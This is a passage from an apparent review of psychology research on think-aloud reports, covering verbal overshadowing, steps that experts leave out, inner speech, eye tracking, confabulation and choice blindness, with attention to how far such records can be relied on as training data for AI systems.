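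Some experimental evidence supports this. Russo and colleagues describe a study by Biehal and Chakravarti, also from 1989, in which people chose between products, some of them while thinking aloud. The talkers and the silent group made the same choices. Biehal and Chakravarti then had everyone think aloud during a second choice, and used what they said to infer how they had made the first. The original talkers had organised their thinking more around the products' attributes and less around brands than the silent group had. The method is indirect, but accuracy scores or a count of the final choices would not have shown this change.

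The same limitation applies to *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a study of questions with a tempting wrong answer. If you overtake the runner in second place, for example, you are now second, but many people's first thought is that you are first. Byrd and colleagues gave ten such questions to 99 people on a university campus, 47 of whom thought aloud. The researchers detected no effect of thinking aloud on how many questions people answered correctly or how often they gave the tempting wrong answer.

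With groups of this size, though, a study will often miss an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. Byrd and colleagues also had everyone, including the silent group, report after each answer whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. This could have made the silent participants more alert to a tempting answer on the next question, though it may not have mattered much, since the researchers saw no sign that people improved over the ten questions. A second study, with 102 people online, had no silent group.

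The recordings also show that the number of right answers is an imperfect measure of how much people reflected. In the campus study, about 20 per cent of the right answers came without any audible second thoughts or reasons, while 28.5 per cent of the answers that matched the lure came after some reflection (for example, "I want to say 1st but, umm, yeah, 1st"). So the talkers could have reflected more than the silent group and still scored similarly, but we can't check this because the silent group left no recordings.

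### Insight problems and verbal overshadowing

Some psychologists think talking is especially harmful when the important part of the thinking is hard to put into words. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that people who described a face they had seen were then worse at recognising it. They called this verbal overshadowing, and proposed that describing something draws attention to the features that are easy to put into words and away from the rest.

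The finding has held up, though the effect may be smaller than it first appeared. In the original experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014), a joint replication by many laboratories, found a gap of about 16 points when people wrote the description after a 20-minute delay, and about 4 points when they wrote it straight after the video. However, describing a face from memory is not the same as thinking aloud.

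In 1993, Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks tested something closer to thinking aloud. They used insight problems, puzzles on which people tend to get stuck until they suddenly see the problem differently. People who had to put their thoughts into words solved fewer of these puzzles, but talking made no difference on problems that people can work through step by step. Ericsson (2002) replied that the procedures in this line of research differed from those he and Simon had recommended, which let people express their thoughts freely. Composing a detailed description of a face, for example, is closer to Ericsson and Simon's Level 3.

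*Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) reviews later experiments with conflicting results. Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg used instructions based on Ericsson and Simon's and found that talking made no difference to performance on any of their insight problems. Kenneth Gilhooly and colleagues also found no particular harm to performance on insight problems, but talking somewhat impaired performance on spatial problems and slightly helped with verbal ones.

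In an experiment by Linden Ball and colleagues, people who thought aloud did about as well as people who worked in silence. People who repeated a fixed string of numbers while they worked did better than both groups, and so did people who had to listen to a recording of digits. Ball and colleagues suggested that the distraction interrupted people's inner speech and let less conscious ideas emerge. If so, inner speech was hindering even the people who worked in silence.

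Macchi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 120 students and two problems. The insight problem showed a deer made of five lines, looking to the right, and the student had to move one line so that the deer looked another way. The other problem was a sum with letters in place of digits, and the student had to work out which digit each letter stood for. Each student had ten minutes for one of the problems, working either aloud or in silence.

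On the deer problem, 57 per cent of the silent students succeeded, compared with 13 per cent of those who talked aloud. On the letter sum, 30 per cent of the silent students succeeded, compared with 80 per cent of the talkers. Pooling the two problems gives success rates of about 43 per cent in silence and 47 per cent aloud, so here again the average would have hidden large differences in opposite directions.

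Macchi and colleagues conclude that people solve insight problems by an unconscious but analytic process, which the effort of talking disrupts. But they call their think-aloud procedure standard while also saying that students had to explain how they were solving the problem, which puts it at Ericsson and Simon's Level 3. The large gain on the letter sum fits the 2011 meta-analysis, which found that explaining improves performance. The experiment also used only one problem of each type. The deer is a picture and the sum is made of symbols, so the results could equally reflect the difference between spatial and verbal problems that Gilhooly and colleagues had found.

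Plain thinking aloud may therefore do no special harm to insight. But asking people to explain can have a large effect, and it can improve performance on one problem while worsening it on another.

### Giving reasons for a preference

In the experiments so far, people were looking for a right answer or recognising a face. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two experiments on what happens when people give reasons for liking something. In the first, 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. The ratings of those who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than the ratings of those who had not. In the second, 243 students chose college courses, and the expert opinion came from evaluations by students who had taken the courses. Analysing reasons again moved people's choices away from expert opinion. Rating every course on every attribute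 did too, apparently because it made the courses seem more alike.

The explanation is similar to the one for verbal overshadowing. Someone asked why they like a Monet may find it easiest to mention that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a rather boring subject. They may then decide, at least for a while, that they like the painting less.

Agreement with experts is a dubious standard for taste, as Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) admit in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. If the experts prefer one jam and you prefer another, there is no harm in eating the one you like. So their experiment used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of them art prints (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous, including a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down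 why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and, with the experimenter out of the room, picked one to take home.

Twenty of the 21 students in the control group (95 per cent) took an art print, compared with 14 of the 22 who had written reasons (64 per cent). About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The students who had given reasons were less satisfied on the combined measure, even though they had rated their posters as highly as the control group had on the day they chose them.

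Wilson and colleagues think that giving reasons changed people's preferences, and that the old preferences came back over the following weeks. Students who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster were the least satisfied, which fits this account, but only six of them answered the follow-up. Students who had given reasons and taken an art print also seemed less happy than control students who had taken one, so choosing the wrong type of poster may not fully explain the dissatisfaction.

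Giving reasons affects some people more than others. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, but people who knew a lot did not. The knowledgeable people gave reasons that were more consistent with each other and with what they had thought before.

Overlapping teams ran the jam, course and poster experiments, and the jam and poster experiments each had fewer than fifty participants. The poster study supports the jam study with a better measure, but it is not an independent replication. A large replication of the poster study by another laboratory would be valuable, particularly with choices that matter more than a free poster.

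### Judgements without a right answer

The meta-analytic average of −.03 comes from tasks that researchers can score, so it can't show whether talking changes what people value. Even the gambles had right answers, because Russo and colleagues told the students to pick the one with the higher average payoff. Suppose they had instead asked which gamble the students preferred, and talking had led students to multiply probabilities by payoffs rather than go by their dislike of long odds. The students' choices would have changed, but without a right answer, the researchers could not have called the change a gain in accuracy.

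People in Biehal and Chakravarti's study chose products, which is closer to a judgement of value. The study suggests that thinking aloud may change which considerations people organise a choice around, even if they choose the same thing. A record of that thinking could therefore predict the choice well but misrepresent how the person would have made it in silence. This matters if a system is supposed to learn the process and apply it to new questions.

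The jam and poster experiments bear most directly on value, but they asked people to give reasons, so they aren't evidence against plain thinking aloud. They are more of a concern for the records AI researchers have wanted, which people mostly write for a reader. A writer facing an unfamiliar question may have few settled views to constrain the reasons they give. In the poster study, the reasons students wrote on the day would have been a poor guide to which poster they would be glad to own a month later.

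For a question such as whether a city should build a tram line, researchers could still randomly assign people to think aloud, give reasons or stay silent, then ask everyone again some weeks later. That would show whether the instructions changed people's answers and whether the change lasted, but not whether the new answers were better.

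## What do spoken reports leave out?

Even when talking doesn't change how someone thinks, a recording of their speech may miss much of what they thought. To measure these omissions, researchers need other evidence, such as a later interview or a record of eye movements, but that evidence also has gaps. People leave things out mainly because practice can make a step automatic, a thought may not be in words, thoughts can come faster than speech, and people may never attend to something that influences them.

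### Steps that have become automatic

Much of the evidence on practised steps comes from surgeons, who have to describe operations to trainees. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, 2008) filmed three specialist surgeons performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, while inexperienced trainees watched. They told the surgeons to "think out loud" and describe their steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could. An interviewer who had reviewed the films then questioned each surgeon closely about what they did and how they decided, a technique called cognitive task analysis. The interviews produced a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions, which the researchers compared with what the surgeons had said during the procedure.

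| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps the surgeon explained how to do | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The decisions on the list included whether the patient was tolerating the procedure and how hard the surgeon could push without causing harm.

Sullivan and colleagues think that years of practice had left the surgeons without conscious access to the missing items. But the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them could still report each item. The interview questions may have reminded the surgeons of things they had noticed at the time, or the surgeons may have worked out what they must have been doing. The researchers also had no standard list to compare with theirs, and some of the decisions come up only with certain patients. A surgeon who finds no polyps, for example,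 doesn't have to choose between a hot and a cold snare to remove them.

Later studies found gaps of a similar size. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open the airway. This time the researchers also interviewed three other surgeons for the list. On average, the teachers left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. In their own interviews, they described 44 per cent of the steps without prompting and 66 per cent after questions meant to recover the rest.

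Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked surgeons to describe how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described it without help left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. One surgeon who went through the full interview gave a more complete account, but one person's result isn't enough to show how well such interviews work in general.

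The surgeons in these studies were teaching rather than just thinking aloud, so they had to choose what a trainee needed to hear. In the colonoscopy study, they also had a patient to look after. The percentages may therefore be too high or too low for a surgeon who simply voices thoughts. They are more relevant to projects that ask specialists to demonstrate and explain their work so that a machine can learn it.

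Experts don't always say less than beginners, either. In *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* (Zeng and Tao, 2026), 12 science teachers and 12 middle school students thought aloud while using computer simulations to answer questions such as which mixture of soils would suit a cactus. Coders found 739 steps in the teachers' protocols and 394 in the students'. The teachers ran deliberate experiments 108 times, compared with 6 for the students, who mostly tried things at random. The teachers knew more science, but they had not done these particular problems hundreds of times, so the steps had had little chance to become automatic. The counts also measure how much each group said, not what share of their thinking they reported, so the teachers may have left out more as well.

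### Thoughts that are not in words

Thinking aloud is easiest for people whose thoughts are already in words. To find out how often thoughts are in words, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a device that beeps at unpredictable moments during the day. They note what they were experiencing when it beeped, and an interviewer later helps them describe it. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) report that about a quarter of waking moments include "unsymbolized thinking", or thinking without words, images or any other symbols. For example, someone leaving the house might wonder whether the oven is off without saying anything to herself or picturing the oven. Inner speech, mental images, feelings and attention to sensations are also common.

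Ericsson and Simon expected people to leave some wordless thoughts unsaid when a task gets hard. If people differ in how much of their thinking is verbal, equally cooperative participants may leave out different amounts.

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) looked for the effects of such differences. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about their inner experience, they recruited 47 with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores. In one task, participants saw five words one at a time and then typed them in order. When the words neither looked nor sounded alike, the high scorers put an average of 4.19 in the right place and the low scorers 3.69. In another task, participants judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. On rhymes with similar spellings, such as "sock" and "clock", the high scorers were right 92 per cent of the time and the low scorers 84 per cent.

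The two groups did equally well when they had to alternate between adding and subtracting, although earlier research had linked inner speech to this kind of switching. Some participants had found another way to keep track, which a sound recording would not pick up. According to a University of Copenhagen news item (2024), they tapped a different finger for each kind of task.

The gap between the groups disappeared among participants who had talked out loud to help themselves with the words or the rhymes. So asking someone with little inner speech to think aloud may give them a tool they would not have used in silence. The resulting protocol would look ordinary, and the researcher could not tell from it that the person had started using words only when asked to speak. But participants chose whether to talk, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution about this result because the study was too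 small to test it well.

They also proposed the term anendophasia for having no experience of inner speech. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, a published commentary on the study, accepts that the results are a contribution but finds no compelling evidence in them that anyone lacks inner speech completely. That seems right, since the study compared people with more and less of it. Questionnaires may also measure the amount poorly. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) found that questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as experience sampling did. The high scorers may still have more inner speech than the low scorers, even if both groups overestimate it.

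### Thoughts too fast to say

A fluent speaker says two or three words a second, while a reader's eyes typically rest on a word for about a quarter of a second. Anyone who thinks aloud while scanning a list will therefore leave out most of what they look at.

*Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 36 Chinese university students filled gaps in English passages with words from a list. For a gap in a phrase about celebrating "the _____ festivals", all but one of the students chose the right word, "traditional". One student who was thinking aloud worked out what part of speech he needed and gave the right answer, but did not describe his rapid search through the list.

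In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* (1990), Hurlburt reports that people may take half an hour to describe one second of experience, and that they often describe several things happening at once, such as an image alongside words. He concludes that thinking aloud can't adequately describe even verbal thought, because speech can follow only one strand at a time.

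Taking half an hour to describe a second of experience doesn't mean that the second contained half an hour's worth of thought. People may spend much of that time finding the right words and answering the interviewer's questions. Hurlburt also relies on these descriptions being accurate, which critics of introspection would dispute. Still, if people do have several thoughts at once, they would have to choose which one to voice, however fast they spoke.

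### Influences that people never notice

The best-known evidence that people can do more than they can describe comes from a simulated sugar factory. The player chooses how many workers to employ on each turn and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the hidden rule:

P(this turn) = 2 × W(this turn) − P(last turn)

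W is the number of workers in hundreds, P is the output in thousands of tons, and both have to stay between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also randomly raises or lowers the output by 1,000 tons.

Suppose the factory made 5,000 tons last turn and the player employs 800 workers this turn. Ignoring the random changes, output rises to 11,000 tons, because 16 − 5 = 11. If the player keeps 800 workers, output falls back to 5,000 tons the next turn and keeps alternating between the two amounts. Players who expect a steady workforce to give steady output will be baffled.

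Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments with tasks of this kind. Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it afterwards. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. People who received instruction and also talked while they worked did get better at control, but talking without instruction made no difference. The people who controlled the system best tended to give worse answers, and some psychologists took this as a sign of two separate kinds of learning, one of them unconscious.

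Buchner and colleagues, who included Berry, offered a simpler explanation. To answer a typical question, a player must predict the factory's next output from its current output and the next workforce. Good players soon get close to 9,000 tons and stay there, so they see only a few of the 144 combinations of output and workforce, while poor players keep missing the target and see more. The researchers had 38 students in Bonn play two rounds of 30 turns and then answer 12 questions. The good players had seen fewer combinations, and students who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly. A second experiment also supported the explanation, but the two experiments together showed that it holds only under certain conditions.

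So the questionnaire partly tested what players had happened to see, and a low score doesn't show that someone couldn't say how they played. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, looked at the sugar factory again and concluded that players' knowledge does seem accessible to consciousness. Dienes and Berry (1997) nevertheless maintain that people can learn to hold such a system at its target without being able to describe freely how to make the decisions. Both may be right, because a player might answer well when a question closely matches something they have seen but have no general rule to offer. Nobody asks such matching questions in a think-aloud session, so what people can describe freely matters more there.

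The sugar factory is in any case an awkward example of an unnoticed influence, because players look at the output and the workforce on every turn. If they fail to notice anything, it is the relation between the two. A 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Hurlburt describes, is closer to the point. They had people write an essay arguing against their own opinion. Compared with a control group, the writers' opinions shifted, but none of the writers detected any change. They may simply have misremembered what they used to think. Either way, their reports would have left out the effect of the essay, and the researchers found it only by comparing the two groups. (Some people give a false reason for a change like this, which is a different failing from leaving the true one out.)

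### What eyes, mouse movements and response times add

Other kinds of process tracing can fill some of these gaps. An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate, many times a second, where on a screen a person is looking. It produces an ordered list of the places where the eyes stopped and how long each stop lasted. It can record a search that is far too quick to describe, and the person doesn't have to put anything into words.

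People can look at a number without using it, and they can think about a number they saw earlier while looking at something else. They also take in some information from the edges of their vision. Yang and colleagues reviewed 47 reading strategies and judged that eye movements alone could reliably identify 13. For instance, eye movements can show that a reader is looking for answers in the order they appear in the text, but not why the reader chose an answer. Three researchers made these judgements without testing whether they could identify the strategies from recordings.

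Even the best eye trackers are accurate only to about 0.3 degrees, or roughly three millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, and they are less accurate when people move. Tracking can also change people's behaviour. Of the 17 students whose eyes Yang and colleagues tracked, 13 reported some bad effect, though most called it slight or said it wore off. One tried not to look at any word for too long because she knew the tracker was recording her.

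Mouselab, a program that psychologists have used since the 1980s, gets similar information without a camera. It hides each piece of information in a box on the screen that opens only while the mouse pointer is over it. The program records which boxes the person opened, in what order and for how long, so there is much less doubt than with an eye tracker about which information was in view. But moving a mouse takes more effort than moving one's eyes, so people may look things up less often, or more systematically, than they would if everything were visible. As with eye tracking, the record doesn't prove that the person used the information they saw.

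Response times are the easiest to collect, since they need only a clock. If one way of solving a problem takes more steps than another, it should usually take longer, so researchers can use response times to test a guess about which way people use. But a response time is a single total, so it can't distinguish ten seconds of arithmetic from ten seconds of hesitation. People also speed up with practice, and some are slower because they are more careful.

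Yang and colleagues describe a study by Williams and Davids in which soccer players watched simulated attacks and had to judge where the final pass would go. The players' think-aloud reports and eye-tracking data agreed about which areas of the screen they attended to as the attack developed. But the reports left out some of the quick shifts of attention, and the eye tracker did not capture what players noticed in their peripheral vision.

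Yang and colleagues found similar agreement between eye movements and spoken report for one of their students, who was filling the gap before "festivals". Her eye movements suggested that she first expected a noun, then read the next word and looked for an adjective. Afterwards she talked about "traditional festivals", which is consistent with this. But only her spoken report showed that she had relied mainly on the two words next to the gap.

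In *Getting inside the expert head* (2018), four leaders of hospital trauma teams wore eye-tracking glasses during ten real resuscitations, then explained their thinking while watching the recordings. This way, doctors don't have to talk to a researcher during an emergency. The recording can also help doctors remember what they thought, but they can use it to reconstruct thoughts they don't remember. Russo and colleagues had the same worry about showing students their own eye movements.

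### One choice, three records

An invented example shows how the records can work together. A woman has to choose between two gambles:

- Gamble A: a 34 per cent chance of $7.10, otherwise nothing
- Gamble B: a 68 per cent chance of $3.90, otherwise nothing

She chooses B. All three strategies the researcher is considering lead to that choice. She may have multiplied each chance by its prize and compared the average payoffs, about $2.41 for A and $2.65 for B. She may have ignored the prizes and picked the option with the better chance. Or she may have compared ratios. B's chance is twice A's, while A's prize is only about 1.8 times B's, so B's advantage in chance is larger than A's advantage in prize.

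A researcher who gave her more gambles of this kind and recorded only her choices could soon tell whether she was using the second strategy, because it picks the better chance however small the prize. The researcher could never tell the other two strategies apart, provided she does the arithmetic correctly. B has the higher average payoff exactly when the ratio of the chances, B to A, is greater than the ratio of the prizes, A to B, so multiplying and comparing ratios always lead to the same choice.

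The researcher has three other pieces of evidence. While choosing, the woman says, "Double the chance. Yeah, that one." She looks at each of the four numbers for about the same time. She chooses in six seconds, but she took at least twenty on every practice problem that required multiplication.

| Strategy | "Double the chance" | Equal looking at all four numbers | Six seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
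| Multiply each chance by its prize | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Take the better chance | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Compare the ratios | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Each record fits two strategies, and only comparing ratios fits all three records. The timing is needed even though it rules out the same strategy as her speech, because people leave things out when they talk. She could have multiplied silently and mentioned the doubling in passing, but six seconds is too short for that.

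The conclusion still depends on which strategies the researcher considered. Suppose the participant had glanced at the prizes, decided that both were too small to matter, and then taken the better chance. She could have said the same words, looked at the same numbers and taken the same time. The researcher could check by lowering B's prize to $3.40. A's prize would then be more than twice B's, so someone comparing ratios should switch to A, while someone who thinks both prizes are too small to matter should still choose B.

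### Filling in the missing step

If people leave out a step only some of the time, a system that learns from think-aloud records can learn the step from the records that include it. A step that nobody mentions may also be recoverable if it affects what people do next. The Game of 24 player never explained why she multiplied five by two. But over thousands of games, players who work backwards from a ten will make different moves from players who simply try multiplying, and a system could learn which rule predicts the moves better.

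Filled-in steps can be useful. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn cricothyrotomy either in the usual way or from materials based on detailed interviews with six surgeons. The group taught from the interviews averaged 17.75 out of 19 when performing the procedure on a model, compared with 15.14 for the other group. The advantage may be partly an artefact, because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching materials, and the two groups had different instructors. Even if the materials produce better trainees, that doesn't show that the surgeons think through those steps when they operate.

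A step that a machine fills in is also a hypothesis, and more data of the same kind may never test it. A system that saw only the woman's choices between gambles could infer that she multiplies. It would predict all of those choices correctly, but it would also predict that she multiplies for a gamble with five possible prizes, where her actual shortcut, comparing two ratios, no longer applies. Similarly, if surgeons never mention how they judge when to stop pushing, a system might infer from their recordings that they stop at a particular bend in the bowel. That rule could work for hundreds of patients and then fail for one whose bowel is tight somewhere else.

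## When do people invent their reasons?

Confabulation is a sincere report of a thought or reason that did not play the part the person claims for it. Because it can sound exactly like a true report, it is harder to notice than a missing step, which a researcher who knows the task well may spot.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case that confabulation is common. They proposed that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead somebody to make it, not by consulting any memory of making it. On their account, an onlooker who knew only the outline of the situation would reason the same way and give much the same answer.

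### Stockings, cords and a detergent

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, interviewers posing as market researchers showed 52 shoppers four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Another 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and they also favoured the right-hand end. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

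They also drew on a problem that Norman Maier set in 1931. People had to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Asked how, one person said that it had just dawned on him, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Before giving this hint, Maier had shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

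In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the average chance of the expected answer doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. These explanations may be partly true. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that such a cue may be only one of several causes, and not always the most important.

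People also said they were influenced by things that had made no difference. In a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Students found the passage equally moving with or without a description of the baby's messy crib, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted the same effect.

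Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the comparison with onlookers more directly. They had women read a long application for a crisis counsellor job and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had spilled coffee at her interview or had been in a car accident. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the application read a one-line description of each detail and predicted its effect. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

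| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated .98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that good academic results make someone seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, under which people count as aware of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than an observer's.

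Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may also have denied that an item's position affected their choice because admitting it would have sounded silly.

### Objections to the questions

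In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller complained that the theory could not be proved wrong, because it could count a mistaken report as a failure of introspection and put a correct one down to the person having a good theory of behaviour. The comparison with onlookers partly answers this, because a report more accurate than the onlookers' guesses would be evidence against the theory.

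Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that put them out of participants' reach. In most of the experiments, a cause is a difference between two groups, and each participant is in only one of them. A woman who has read about the spilled coffee can't compare her rating with the one she would have given without reading about it. Smith and Miller also criticised the statistics, and when they reanalysed the job application study, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their own mental processes. Each correlation in the table compares only five pairs of averages, so it can't show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her. Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask when people have access to their mental processes instead of whether they do.

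Ericsson and Simon accepted the results but attributed them to the questions participants were asked. In one experiment, the interviewer told the participant that he or she had taken more electric shock than average and asked why, but the participant's thoughts at the time would not have included a comparison with other people. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson believed people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they reach. According to the short-term memory model, these are the things people can report.

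They also noticed that, in Maier's results, people who said the pendulum had come to them in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. This suggests that people forgot the hint when their thinking had no intermediate steps that they could recall. But it does not explain why people credited the useless hint, since they were then inventing a reason, not just forgetting one.

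Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argued that the stocking study fails one of their requirements for a test of awareness because it didn't ask about what directly drove the choice. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the best so far, as Nisbett and Wilson had also suggested in similar terms. People who shop this way will tend to choose a pair on the right without thinking about position, so they can truthfully deny that position influenced them. They might have been able to describe the rule they did follow if asked. In a commentary, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the quality of such evidence depends on the questions, but thought the review understated the case for unconscious influences.

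*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-reading of the stocking study, draws a related distinction between the causes of a decision process and its parts. A stocking's position is a cause of the shopper's decision process but not a part of it, so a shopper who overlooks position hasn't failed to introspect on the process. When shoppers explained themselves, they may have been reasoning or remembering rather than introspecting.

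These objections make the stocking study poor evidence that people can't observe their own thinking. They matter less for predicting what a shopper will do next. She may be right that she chose the last pair because it looked finer to her. But a system that learned from her explanation would look for finer stockings and miss that she is likely to pick whatever is on the right of the next display.

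### Defending a choice they did not make

A newer method gives people something false to explain. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes a 2005 experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants spoke up about the swap on only 13 per cent of these trials. Johansson and colleagues put the figure at no more than 26 per cent when they include swaps that people mentioned in interviews afterwards. On the other trials, people generally went along with the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

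Johansson and colleagues then looked for signs that a reason was invented. They had 80 people choose between 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds for each pair, and explain six of the choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. After removing the swaps that people detected and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They counted hesitations, laughter, hedges such as "perhaps", specific details and positive words, among many other features.

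The two sets of explanations were nearly indistinguishable. When people talked for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives when describing faces they had really chosen, but neither difference appeared in the recordings from the earlier experiment. These two differences were the only statistically significant results in more than fifty comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

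People may make up their reasons even for their real choices, or they may be describing the photograph in their hand, whether or not it shows the face they chose and whatever they remember about choosing. Some of the reasons may also have been true of the original choice. One participant who had received the wrong photograph said, "I like big eyes", and the face they had chosen may have had big eyes too. Four seconds spent on a stranger's face also involves far less thought than most people give to a decision that matters to them.

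Better questions seem to help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an expert interviewer guided participants in describing how they had made some of their choices. For those choices, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that the interview gave people better access to their decision, but it may only have helped them remember the face. Some people may also notice swaps without reporting them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presented evidence of this from people's behaviour and pupil size.

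### Stated and fitted weights

People are much better at reporting how much each feature of an option mattered to them. Researchers call these amounts weights and can estimate them from a person's choices. Suppose a house-hunter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. On a scale from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen.

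Value of A = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715

Value of B = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.48

She should choose A. Someone who weighted the two features equally would choose B. Over many such choices, only some sets of weights will fit what a person does.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine features. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights that fitted their choices was .80 in one study of homes, .86 in another and .57 for films. The researchers had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was .44, and only three guessed .80 or higher.

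About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages for homes only to .75 and .82. Morris and colleagues think that some earlier studies found less accuracy because they assumed that everyone weighs up all the features, when only about 40 per cent of their participants did so. The others used shortcuts, such as counting every feature they cared about equally. People described these methods less accurately. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified theirs correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

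Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' estimates of the weights correlated about .63 with the fitted weights for homes and .32 for films, well below the participants' own figures. So the participants knew something that an onlooker couldn't work out from their choices. They may have remembered how they chose, or already known something about their tastes before the experiment. Morris and colleagues think this prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

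This is good evidence that people can know what they weigh, but the conditions were favourable. Participants saw the features listed in a table and were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Such a table would not include a stocking's position in a row. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's own ratings of their insight didn't predict it, so researchers can't identify reliable reporters by asking people how well they know themselves.

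### Which reports are riskiest?

The risk of confabulation depends largely on what a person needs to know to answer. The table gives hypothetical remarks from someone choosing a home, starting with the kind of report least likely to be confabulated.

| Report | Example | How invention gets in |
|---|---|---|
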